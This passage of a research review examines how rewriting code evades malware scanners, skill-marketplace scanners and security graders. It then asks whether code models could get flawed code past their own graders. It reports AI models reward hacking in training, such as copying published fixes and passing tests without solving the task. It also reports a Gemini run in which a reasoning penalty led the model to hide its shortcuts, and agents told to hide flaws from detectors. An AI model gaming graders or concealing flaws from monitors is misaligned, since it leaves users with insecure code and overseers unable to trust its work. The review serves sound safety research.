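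Although the title refers to malware, the functions were vulnerable or safe, not malicious. They came from the Devign dataset, where audits found that a third or more of the functions labeled vulnerable had no real flaw. With 20 functions in each group, one changed answer moves a figure by five percentage points. The study also gives only one "before" score for each model, although the models saw both the C source and its compiled form, so the change of format may explain some of the effect. Still, the rise in false alarms is large enough to take seriously, and a much larger test on Python packages found the same pattern.

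### Python packages

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors on 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless Python packages. One detector, GuardDog, applies written rules. The other three are classifiers that learn from several hundred features, including counts of sensitive function calls and measures of how random the text looks. The researchers set each detector to a false-positive rate of 1% and rewrote the malicious packages separately for each one, using that detector's score as a guide.

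| Detector | Recall, original | Recall, rewritten | Minimum evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.6% | 1.0% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% | 93% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% | 87% |
| XGBoost | 95.3% | 24.3% | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. XGBoost flagged 95.3% of the original packages and 24.3% of the rewritten ones, so it lost at least 74% of its original detections, even if it had already flagged every package in the second group before rewriting. Montaruli and colleagues report an overall success rate of 87.42% for their rewrites. They chose types of rewrite designed so that they should preserve behaviour, tested the rewriting code and checked the results on some real malicious packages. These checks are weaker evidence that behaviour was preserved than running every package would be.

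They also ran detectors on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days, of which 354 were malicious. XGBoost's recall was 68%, compared with 95% on the research dataset, although nobody had rewritten these packages to defeat it. It found 242 malicious releases and raised 1,210 false alarms, or five for each malicious release it found. If its recall had dropped to 24.3%, as in the rewriting test, it would have found about 86, with 14 false alarms for each. False alarms are a serious problem for a registry with few staff. PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many.

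Montaruli and colleagues looked for such disguises in real malware. They ran two versions of XGBoost on the 80 days of releases, which together found 254 malicious packages. Of these, 66 (26%) showed signs of the kinds of rewrite in the study. In a later 37-day period, a retrained version found 92 malicious packages, of which 40 (43%) showed such signs. Both shares cover only packages that a detector caught. If disguise works, the best-disguised packages are missing from the count, and the true share could be higher. Many malware authors may also skip disguise because they don't need it.

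Guo and colleagues ran a standard obfuscation tool, without adjusting it to any detector, on 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages from their test set. The table compares scores on the original test set and the obfuscated packages. The false-positive rates are approximate because they are calculated from the reported counts. The comparison is also inexact because only some of the test packages went through the tool.

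| Detector | Recall, original | Recall, obfuscated | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (written rules) | 94% | 81% | 6% | 2% |
| SAP (random forest) | 78% | 47% | 6% | 15% |
| Cerebro (fine-tuned language model) | 86% | 77% | 8% | 21% |
| Hercule (uses CodeQL) | 84% | 83% | 8% | 14% |
| SocketAI (two prompted language models) | 88% | 87% | 7% | 19% |
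| GPT-4.1 (prompted alone) | 98% | 99% | 5% | 63% |
| PyGuard (Guo and colleagues' own) | 99% | 99% | under 1% | 2% |

GuardDog's recall was 94% in Guo and colleagues' test and 6.6% in Montaruli and colleagues' test, but the two figures can't be compared directly. The datasets differ, and Guo and colleagues counted every GuardDog alert, while Montaruli and colleagues allowed it only 1% false positives. Within each study, the recall of GuardDog and of the random forest fell after the rewriting, and it fell much more when the researchers had tailored the rewrites to the detector.

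After obfuscation, GuardDog flagged fewer packages, both malicious and harmless, as would be expected because its rules match particular text and obfuscation changes that text. GPT-4.1 still caught nearly all the malware, but it also flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless packages, and it seems to have treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. It would have appeared almost perfectly robust in a test that used only malicious samples.

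That habit does less harm on a real registry than you might expect from the 63% figure, because few harmless packages there are obfuscated. A registry could even refuse packages that nobody can read. But the habit helps only when malicious code is visibly disguised, and Unit 42's rewritten scripts looked fairly ordinary.

PyGuard did best. It uses a language model to turn code into a sequence of actions, such as opening a connection and then sending data, and compares the sequence with 304 patterns from known packages. Renaming variables doesn't change the sequence, so this design should resist simple rewrites. However, the study didn't test any rewrites designed to evade PyGuard. Malicious packages also tend to share code. The 8,543 packages that Guo and colleagues used to find the patterns contained only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code. The test packages came from the same collection,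 so they probably contained much of the same code. On newer packages, PyGuard's recall was 94%.

### Add-ons for coding agents

Skills, the add-on packages in OpenClaw's marketplace, can cause harm through their program files or through plain-English instructions to an AI agent. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,613 malicious skills from that marketplace to test eight scanners that check skills before installation.

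They altered the skills in two ways. Rewriting expressed the malicious content differently but mostly left it where the scanner could read it. It evaded most of the scanners that rely on fixed rules more than 80% of the time, though it evaded one only 67.7% of the time. Hiding kept the malicious content out of the scanner's view until an agent ran the skill, and it evaded each of the eight scanners at least 90% of the time.

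Only the rewriting result concerns how a scorer judges equivalent code. A scanner never evaluates hidden content, so it would miss that content even if it correctly classified everything it read. A developer can respond to hiding by having the scanner read more of the package or reject what it can't read, but neither step would help against content that the scanner reads and misclassifies. Some of the changes that Ji and colleagues class as rewriting also moved material out of a scanner's view, so the 80% figure may overstate the effect of rewriting alone.

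The conditions favoured the adversary, because all the scanners are open source and Ji and colleagues assumed that an attacker could read their rules and prompts and rescan each version. Every skill in the collection matched a published list of known threats, so the test did not measure how well the scanners detect malicious skills that nobody has noticed. Two scanners that use language models as judges were tested on a random sample of only 100 skills, because running them on the full set would have cost too much. OpenClaw's own scan, which VirusTotal provides, was not among the eight scanners tested.

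In the main test, Ji and colleagues checked that the text essential to each attack was still present, but did not run the malicious skills. They separately ran useful skills on a benchmark of 87 tasks and found no measurable loss of performance after either kind of change. A later experiment gave better evidence that the malware still worked, because a run-time monitor detected harmful behaviour from rewritten skills almost as often as from the originals.

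That experiment used 622 malicious skills from another collection. It also compared a conventional scanner, which the researchers had used to develop the rewrites, with a language-model agent that was simply asked whether a skill was malicious.

| Scorer | Recall, original | Recall, rewritten | Recall, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner used to develop the rewrites | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Language-model agent | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |

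Rewriting reduced the agent's recall by under five percentage points and the scanner's by nearly 90, so a rewrite that sharply reduces one scorer's recall may barely affect another's. This doesn't establish that language models judge skills more robustly, because the rewrites targeted the scanner, not the agent. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between the effects of random and optimised text when they tested language models on vulnerable code.

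Hiding also caused false alarms. On harmless skills from a separate benchmark, the scanner's false-positive rate rose from 2% to 30% when the skills used the same packaging, and the agent's rose from 0% to 38%. After rewriting, the rates were only 2% and 4%. Both scorers sometimes detected concealment but couldn't distinguish harmful hidden content from harmless content.

### From laboratory tests to commercial products

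Most of these experiments tested a single scorer whose only input was a file or package. A commercial product may also have information that rewriting the code doesn't change, such as who sent the file, which website it contacts and how many other people received it.

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes an August 2025 phishing campaign in which attackers emailed an image file containing a hidden script. The script was meant to lead the recipient to a page that would probably have asked for a password. Microsoft believes a language model helped disguise the script with a method the company had not seen before. Its email filter still blocked the campaign, because the script led to a web domain with known links to phishing, the emails had an unusual pattern of senders and recipients, and the presence of disguised code counted against the file.

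This is one case, reported by the company that sells the filter, and a vendor can't describe attacks it didn't notice. Microsoft also based its belief that an AI system wrote the disguise partly on its own AI assistant's assessment. Still, the account shows how a product can stop an attack even when the code is unfamiliar.

Suppose rewriting gets malicious files past a product's code scanner 87% of the time, while the product's other checks miss 20% of attacks. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.87 × 0.20, or about 17%, of attacks get through. Even if the failures tend to occur together, the share can't exceed 20%, because every attack must also get past the other checks. Both figures assume that rewriting doesn't affect those checks. If they also analyse the code, they may fail on the same files, as two independently built analysers often did on the JavaScript flaws that Cao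 and colleagues rewrote.

Tests on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of commercial engines, fall between laboratory tests and tests of a full product. Thirteen engines flagged one of Unit 42's phishing scripts before it was rewritten and none did afterwards, even four days later, but that is a single chosen example. Scano and colleagues altered Android apps, checked that they still worked, and found that detections on VirusTotal fell by roughly half. Rewrites prepared against one detector can therefore reduce detection by products that the researchers had no access to, though by less than they reduce it on the intended target. VirusTotal's engines receive the file without the email or web traffic that helped Microsoft's filter, so these results may overstate how much rewriting would reduce detection on a protected computer.

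The laboratory rates are a better guide when a decision depends only on the code. That is nearly the case for a skill marketplace that automatically approves whatever its scanner classifies as benign, and for a grader that scores a code model's output during training, since the grader has no sender or web traffic to examine.

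## How easily could a code model get past its own security grader?

In most experiments so far, researchers looked for rewrites that would change a verdict. A code model could get flawed code past its own grader in three ways. In selection, a developer or tool keeps asking the model for new versions until one passes the scan. In training, the model receives a reward for each clean scan and gradually learns to write code that the grader passes. In deliberate evasion, the model writes code intended to hide a flaw from the grader.

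| Route | Ability the model needs | Feedback | Attempts | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Enough variety that some version passes | Pass or fail, often with the line that caused the alert | A few to a few dozen per task | None |
| Training on the grader's reward | Some flawed programs must already pass by luck | A score for every program | Hundreds of thousands in one training run | None |
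| Deliberate evasion | Recognising the flaw and predicting what the grader will miss | Helpful but not essential | Possibly one | An instruction or a goal of its own |

Of the three routes by which flawed code can get past the grader, only deliberate evasion requires a motive. Selection and training let flawed code through because they keep whatever passes the grader, even if everyone involved wants secure code. Evidence that a model doesn't want to hide flaws is therefore reassuring only about deliberate evasion.

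### Trying until the scan is clean

Automated repair tools select code partly by whether it clears a security scanner's alert. GitHub's Copilot Autofix, for example, proposes changes meant to resolve code-scanning alerts. When evaluating the tool, GitHub counts a fix as successful if the alert is gone and the project's tests still pass. An edit that clears the alert but leaves the flaw in place can meet that standard, because the project's ordinary tests often won't reveal that the flaw remains.

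*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) used a similar measure to test a repair pipeline with four Claude models on 26 prompts. The average number of analyser findings fell by 42% when the model received a validator's report on its code, and by 57% when it also received the analyser's own findings. A count of alerts can't show whether the models achieved the larger reduction by repairing more flaws or only by changing whatever had triggered the alerts.

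Other systems simply retry after an alert. In one test in *SecureForge* (2026), a model is shown which line caused the alert and rewrites the program until the analyser finds nothing or the model has used 36 retries.

A little arithmetic shows what such a loop does. Suppose each attempt is independent, and let *s* be the chance that it is secure and passes the scan, and *m* the chance that it is flawed but the scan misses the flaw. The first program to pass is then flawed with probability

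*m* / (*s* + *m*).

Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed Python samples by hand and found that 39% were vulnerable. With CodeQL's recall and precision on those samples, *m* is about 0.26 and *s* about 0.54. Selecting only the programs that pass would therefore lower the vulnerable share a little, from 39% to about 32%.

On a task that the model nearly always gets wrong, the result is much worse. Suppose 98% of its attempts are flawed, and the scanner catches 90% of flaws and raises no false alarms. A single attempt has a 9.8% chance of putting a flawed program through. Over 36 attempts, some program will almost certainly pass, and the chance that the loop lets a flawed one through rises to about 82%. The scanner is just as accurate, but it has many more chances to make a mistake, and the first mistake ends the loop. Real attempts aren't independent, and telling the model where the flaw is should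 make a repair more likely than this calculation assumes.

A clean scan is also weaker evidence of security than it sounds, even when the code hasn't been selected to pass. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran two analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, on 1,355 Python samples. Neither analyser found anything in 654 of them, but an AI agent produced at least partial evidence of a working exploit for 95 of those 654 (14.5%). The samples came from collections of risky or insecure code, so the rate for ordinary software is probably lower. The same small language model proposed the flaws and tested them, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

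Le and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise its code in response to a security check. GPT-5.4-mini solved 119 tasks from CWEval, a benchmark that runs each program against tests of function and security. It then had up to five rounds to improve its programs, with feedback from one of four sources, none of which had access to the benchmark's tests. The table gives the gains from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points.

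| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdict | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Language model that reads the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model that writes tests and their expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |
| FALCON, which attacks the program and judges the record of the run | 33.3 | 25.2 |

The CodeQL result is mildly reassuring. Performance on the hidden tests improved at least as much as CodeQL's verdict, so there is no sign that the model was mainly learning to avoid alerts. But the gains were only six and eight programs.

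When the language model that reads code was the judge, about 19 more programs passed its review, but no more passed the hidden tests. Some of those programs may still have had flaws, and others may never have had any, since Le and colleagues found that two similar judges flagged about half of the secure cases. A revision that removed a false alarm would raise the judge's score without making the program safer. The hidden tests also require a program to work, so a revision that fixed a flaw but broke a feature would not count as a gain. The result shows that the judge's approval was a poor measure of progress, but it doesn't show how many flaws the judge missed.

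### Turning a verdict into a reward

Selection leaves the model unchanged, so it starts each new task with the same tendencies. In reinforcement learning, a program that passes by luck makes similar programs more likely next time. Reinforcement learning also involves far more attempts. Le and colleagues trained on 655 tasks, with eight programs per task in each of 50 passes through the data, or about 262,000 graded programs.

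A careless reward would teach the model to write nothing, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues designed their system, SecCoderX, to prevent this. Besides using the trained detector's verdict, the system compares each program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training. The length score, *r*<sub>len</sub>, is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. A structure score, *r*<sub>ast</sub>, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the two programs' syntax matches, ignoring names. With one point for correct formatting, the total is

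*r* = *r*<sub>format</sub> + *r*<sub>vul</sub> + *r*<sub>len</sub> + *r*<sub>vul</sub> × *r*<sub>len</sub> × (1 + *r*<sub>ast</sub>),

where *r*<sub>vul</sub> is the detector's score, either 2 (secure) or 0 (flagged). Here are three made-up cases:

| Program | Detector's score | Length score | Structure score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit, classified as secure | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
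| Original program, flagged | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Empty program, classified as secure | 2 | −2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The empty program does worse than the flagged one, as intended. But the small edit earns 7.6 points whether it repaired the flaw or the detector missed it. The safeguards keep the model close to its original program, and a program with a hidden flaw can be as close as a repaired one. Only the detector can tell them apart, and its average recall across four benchmarks was 81%, with a precision of 59%.

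*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used a simpler reward, weighted 0.6 for whether the code works and 0.4 for Bandit's findings. It gave partial credit for code that parses, runs or prints something, because the small model being trained almost never passed a test. In the pilot evaluation, each version of the model answered 20 prompts, and Bandit found nothing wrong with any of the programs. One version produced valid Python for only 15% of the prompts, so code that could not run earned the full 0.4 for security. Because every program got the same security score, the pilot can't show whether the reward made code safer or whether the model learned to exploit it.

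### Are the flaws gone or only missed?

Answering this properly would require training a model on a scorer's verdicts, then using an independent test to measure how many of the programs the scorer passes still contain the flaw. No published experiment appears to report that number. Two studies come close, because they trained models using a security scorer and then ran separate tests on the resulting programs.

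Wu and colleagues evaluated their models on CyberSecEval, which scans code with static rules, and on CWEval, which runs it. The table gives the share of tasks for which each benchmark rated the code secure.

| Model | Static benchmark, before | Static benchmark, after | Run-time tests, before | Run-time tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5% | 73.6% | 23.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4% | 68.7% | 32.8% | 42.0% |
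| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5% | 69.4% | 33.6% | 38.7% |

All three models improved on both benchmarks, so training on the detector's verdicts seems to have removed some real flaws. CodeLlama is the worrying case because it gained nine points on the static benchmark but only one task out of 119 when the code ran. One would expect this gap if the model had partly learned to write code that looks secure, though the benchmarks also differ in their tasks. Wu and colleagues don't report how much the detector's own verdicts improved, so readers can't compare that improvement with the benchmark gains.

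Le and colleagues did make that comparison, training two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a reward split equally between working code and security. The runs differed only in what scored security. One run used the static analyser from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, and another used SecCodePRM, a model trained to score how secure code is. The trained models then attempted 164 new tasks, which came with their own tests. The table gives the share of tasks for which the program both worked and was secure.

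| Source of the security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Both together | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. But when the smaller model was trained with only the static analyser or only SecCodePRM as its scorer, its results on the new tasks eventually fell while its reward was still rising. Ordinary overfitting to the 655 training tasks can't fully explain this, because the model trained with FALCON went through the same tasks the same number of times and its results held up better. Averaging the two weaker scorers did not help.

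This is the best available evidence that training can exploit a security scorer, but it doesn't isolate missed flaws. A program fails the final test if it is insecure or doesn't work, and the combined score doesn't show which kind of failure became more common. The models are also small by current standards. A larger model might find more ways to satisfy a weak grader, or it might write secure code more easily. In this study the larger model did better under every reward, and the drop in scores was clearest in the smaller one.

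### What happens with other kinds of grader

Most coding models train on tests of whether their code works, so there is much more evidence about how those tests fail than about how security graders fail. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested how often they would accept a wrong solution, using 49 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, Rajan gave an attacking model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct repair, and told it to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct one, and counted the task as hackable if they behaved differently.

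| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affected a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the correct repair | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure of wrong patches, because a patch that differs from the official one elsewhere may be a valid alternative. On either measure, the newer model defeated more than twice as many tasks as the older one with the same prompt. A grader that looks adequate against one generation of models may therefore be inadequate against the next.

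These percentages don't carry over to security scanners. The attacker could read the tests, and some of its patches worked only on the exact inputs in those tests. That trick wouldn't work on a scanner, which has no expected outputs to copy, though scanners have other weaknesses. Rajan also told the models to cheat, so the table measures their ability to cheat, not how often they would do so unprompted.

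Rajan examined solutions that other developers had accepted as training data because the solutions passed their tests. Of 873 solutions from the training set of one open coding model, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct repair on a case in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong. In two other public training sets, the share was 5.4% and 2.3%. Many of these were probably honest mistakes, but a few clearly targeted the tests, such as a patch with a special case for the exact path that a test checked. Another patch passed the tests even though it made a login service stop requiring an encrypted connection. Model developers can thus reward a security flaw without using a security grader, by training on solutions that passed tests that don't check for it.

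Graders that read code without running it have also failed in training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes training models to build web pages. When the grader judged the source code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A grader that operated each page in a browser didn't have this problem. Trained vulnerability detectors also respond to length, so they could have a similar problem, although the Qwen team's experiment didn't involve security.

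The same team trained a model to repair software and added a monitor that penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the published repair. Without the monitor, the model used a shortcut to pass the tests on 28.57% of tasks. Adding the monitor reduced this to 0.56% and raised legitimate successes from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, these figures rely on the same monitor that was used in training, so any shortcut it failed to detect would have gone unpenalised and been counted as a legitimate success.

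That possibility is realistic, because recognising shortcuts is hard. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on detection when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These scores are averages of F1, not the share of hacks found. The best models of late 2026 are stronger, but they would also have to monitor stronger models.

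### Penalising what shows

Google observed this problem in one of its own training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

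According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common during the run, so the penalty neither exposed the shortcuts nor reduced them. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the first run.

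A security grader's alert is a visible sign of a problem, as the written reasoning was here. Training against such a sign can remove it while the problem remains, and Google's result shows that this can happen in practice without anyone intending it. The result also matters for the common safety measure of reading a model's reasoning for signs that it is gaming its grader. If training has already penalised such remarks, their absence is only weak evidence that the model is not gaming its grader.

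The finding doesn't show how often a code model would learn to avoid a scanner's alerts. It comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, and the penalty applied to what the model wrote about its work, not to the code. It is also much easier for a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts than to come across a way of restructuring a program that keeps a flaw but avoids the alert.

### Hiding a flaw on purpose

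To hide a flaw deliberately, a model would need to recognise it, keep it working, and predict what the grader would miss, perhaps with only one attempt. Access to the grader would make this easier, as it did for some of the rewrites Sun and colleagues tested on language models.

There is good evidence that current models have some of this ability. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, July 2026) reported that a coding agent instructed to hide flaws evaded each of four language-model detectors more than 90% of the time. Rule-based analysers are harder to evade, but in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes suppressed alerts from one of them, CodeQL, when told to do so. It never did so when asked only to make the code more readable.

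The researchers supplied the motive in all these experiments, so a high success rate doesn't show how often a model would hide a flaw without being asked. Most of the evidence on whether models are inclined to do so comes from the companies that build them. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. This is encouraging, but a model that doesn't interfere with a monitor can still write code that a scanner misjudges. A company's tests also cover only the situations its staff thought of.

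Developers report gaming of graders far more often than sabotage. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi says that its models tended towards reward hacking in early experiments. Some downloaded a newer version of the software they were supposed to repair and copied the solution. Xiaomi added training examples in which the model recognises such a mistake and corrects it. It also had a separate agent attack the training tasks until it could find no more exploits, and this agent found many weaknesses that the company's own clean-up had missed. Newer models may cheat less, since Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

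Copying a published solution earns a model its reward with less work. It doesn't imply any wish to leave software insecure, though the two may be connected. Rajan cites research by MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, in which models that learned reward hacking in real coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. If that also holds for security graders, training with a weak one could make a model more inclined to deceive, as well as better at getting flawed code past the grader.

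## Could any scorer be immune to rewriting?

Rewriting made nearly every scorer in these tests lose some detections or raise more false alarms. A scorer immune to rewriting would have to give the same verdict to any two programs that behave alike, without simply flagging everything. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 shows that no scorer can do this for every possible program.

### Rice's theorem

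Rice proved that no program can correctly decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Ever deleting a file is a property of behaviour, because two programs that do the same things either both have it or both lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as containing an if-statement, which any parser can check.

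Suppose there were a scorer S that always determines whether a program would delete a file. Take any program Q, and build a new program that first runs Q where it can't touch any files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when Q finishes, so we could use S to determine whether Q finishes or runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every Q, so S can't exist.

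The theorem also limits scorers that are merely consistent. Suppose a scorer always reaches a verdict and always gives equivalent programs the same one. Being flagged is then a property of a program's behaviour, and the scorer decides that property by definition. By Rice's theorem, the property must be trivial, so the scorer flags either everything or nothing. Any other scorer that always reaches a verdict must give different verdicts to some pair of equivalent programs. The theorem doesn't show whether anyone would write those two programs.

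### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, used a similar argument about viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs. If a detector D could correctly determine whether any program is a virus, someone could write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other programs only if D classifies it as not a virus. D would then be wrong about that program, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct.

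| D's verdict on the program | What the program does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Infects nothing | False alarm |
| Not a virus | Infects other programs | Missed virus |

D is wrong in both cases, and if it never returns an answer, it also fails. No perfect detector can therefore exist.

Cohen used the same trick to show that no program can always determine whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. He imagined two variants that each run the equivalence checker on the pair, then behave differently if it finds them equivalent and identically if it doesn't. Testing scorers with rewritten code is limited in the same way, because no tool can determine whether every rewrite is equivalent to the original.

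Cohen still thought that some detection scheme could catch any particular virus, just as some virus could evade any particular scheme. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, found an exception. They counted a virus as detected only if the detector flags every program infected with it, flags nothing else and always finishes. Cohen had shown that every detector *A* fails on some virus *V*, which might be a different virus for each detector. Chess and White described a single virus on which every detector fails:

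- Cohen: ∀*A* ∃*V* such that *A* does not detect *V*.
- Chess and White: ∃*V* ∀*A* such that *A* does not detect *V*.

Their virus has an unlimited number of forms, which differ in a routine that controls whether the copy spreads. That routine can be any program, so for any detector, one possible form of the virus contains that detector, and Cohen's contradiction follows. Even someone who had a sample and fully understood it could not write an error-free detector for this virus. The result holds even if the detector is allowed to flag other viruses too.

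Chess and White saw little practical danger in this. A contradictory program does nothing if a detector flags it, and no user would object to the false alarm. Real antivirus products would already raise false alarms on an enormous number of files that will never exist on anyone's computer. Chess and White thought Cohen's result was useful in practice mainly because it let experts dismiss any claim to detect all viruses, "known and unknown", without studying it in detail.

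### A scorer that errs in only one direction

None of these results rules out a scorer that never passes bad code, as long as it may also reject good code. Such a scorer passes a program only when it can show that the program is safe, and flags everything else, including any program it can't finish analysing in time.

Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Extensionality*, give three small programs that show how this works:

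```
A:  x = 10;   while (x > 0)  x = x - 1;
B:  x = 10;   while (x > 1)  x = x - 2;
C:  x = -9;   while (x < 0)  x = x + 2;
```

Suppose each program then reads position `x` of a one-element array, so the read is in bounds only if `x` is 0. The scorer tracks only the lowest and highest values `x` could have. In program B, `x` takes the values 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, which the scorer records as a range from 0 to 10. The loop stops once `x` is at most 1, so the scorer computes a final range of 0 to 1. It can't rule out 1 because it hasn't recorded that `x` is always even.

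| Program | Actual final value | Range the scorer computes | Is the read safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 to 0 | Yes | Pass |
| B | 0 | 0 to 1 | Yes | Flag (false alarm) |
| C | 1 | 0 to 1 | No | Flag |

The computed range always includes every value that `x` can take. For any rewrite of program C that still reads position 1, the range will include 1, so the scorer will flag it. For this type of flaw, the scorer's recall and complete resistance are both 100% under any set of rewrites.

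Its verdicts on safe code do depend on how the code is written, since A and B always end with the same value but only A passes. Bruni and colleagues prove that every analyser of this kind treats some equivalent programs differently, unless it makes no approximation or can't tell any programs apart. They also prove that, for infinitely many such analysers, no automatic procedure can rewrite every program that causes a false alarm into an equivalent one that doesn't.

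A one-sided scorer would make a safer grader than those in the previous section. If the scorer has no bugs and correctly models the programming language, a code model could not earn a reward by disguising a flaw of the type the scorer checks for. The model might still learn to avoid any code that is hard for the scorer to analyze. CodeQL is not one-sided, because it treats a call without a summary as passing on no taint.

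### Restricting the programs

Rice's and Cohen's arguments also depend on allowing every possible program. If a program has no loops or recursion, it can follow only a limited number of paths, and a scorer can in principle check them all. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces virus detection with a related question that an algorithm can decide for a large class of program behaviours, about the risk of running a program.

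Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, object that the classic proofs give programs unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. They studied unpacking, in which malware decompresses or decrypts hidden code and then runs it. No algorithm can always detect unpacking in a program with unlimited resources, but an algorithm can if the program's memory is limited. A program with limited memory has a limited number of possible states, so if it runs long enough without finishing, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever.

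In practice this may not help much, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with about 2,470 digits. A scorer could not check them one by one, so it would need a shortcut or have to accept some false alarms.

### Robust to which rewrites?

It is also possible to limit the rewrites that a scorer must withstand. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2007), in *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, define a detector's reliability separately for each kind of rewrite. Let *M* be a known piece of malware and *O*(*M*) its rewritten version. Write *M* ↪ *P* if program *P* is infected with *M*, and *D*(*P*, *M*) = 1 if the detector reports *M*, or a variant of it, in *P*. For every *M* and *P*:

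- *D* is complete for *O* if *O*(*M*) ↪ *P* implies *D*(*P*, *M*) = 1, so it never misses the rewritten malware.
- *D* is sound for *O* if *D*(*P*, *M*) = 1 implies *O*(*M*) ↪ *P*, so it raises no false alarms.

(Researchers who analyse programs for flaws often use these words the other way round. Bruni and colleagues call an analyser sound if it misses nothing and incomplete if it raises false alarms.)

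Suppose a scanner replaces every variable name with a standard one before comparing a program with known malware. It is complete for renaming, but it may miss a copy whose statements are in a different order. Whether the scanner is robust therefore depends on which rewrites are considered. Completeness is also a stronger claim than a high test score, because a completeness proof covers every program that the rewrite could produce. Complete resistance only measures how often a scorer kept its alerts on a particular set of samples.

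Dalla Preda (2008), an extended version with the same title, compares three designs. Matching fixed signatures is generally sound but not complete. A detector that Christodorescu and others built to recognise malicious behaviour is complete for several common kinds of rewrite. A third design, which uses model checking (an automatic search through a program's possible states), is generally sound but complete for only some of those rewrites.

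These proofs assume that the tools a detector relies on work perfectly. For example, a detector may need a map of which instruction can run after which, and extracting that map from a compiled program is difficult. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda argued that their rewrites would defeat Christodorescu's detector, partly by causing errors in the tool that recovers instructions from compiled code. This doesn't contradict the completeness proof, which covered other rewrites and assumed that the tool worked correctly.

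### How hard is exact static analysis?

Moser and colleagues also made a more general argument against detecting malware by static analysis alone. It is based on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable can be true or false and each condition involves three variables. The task is to determine whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions.

3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Bueno and colleagues showed that detecting unpacking is also NP-complete when a program's running time is limited.

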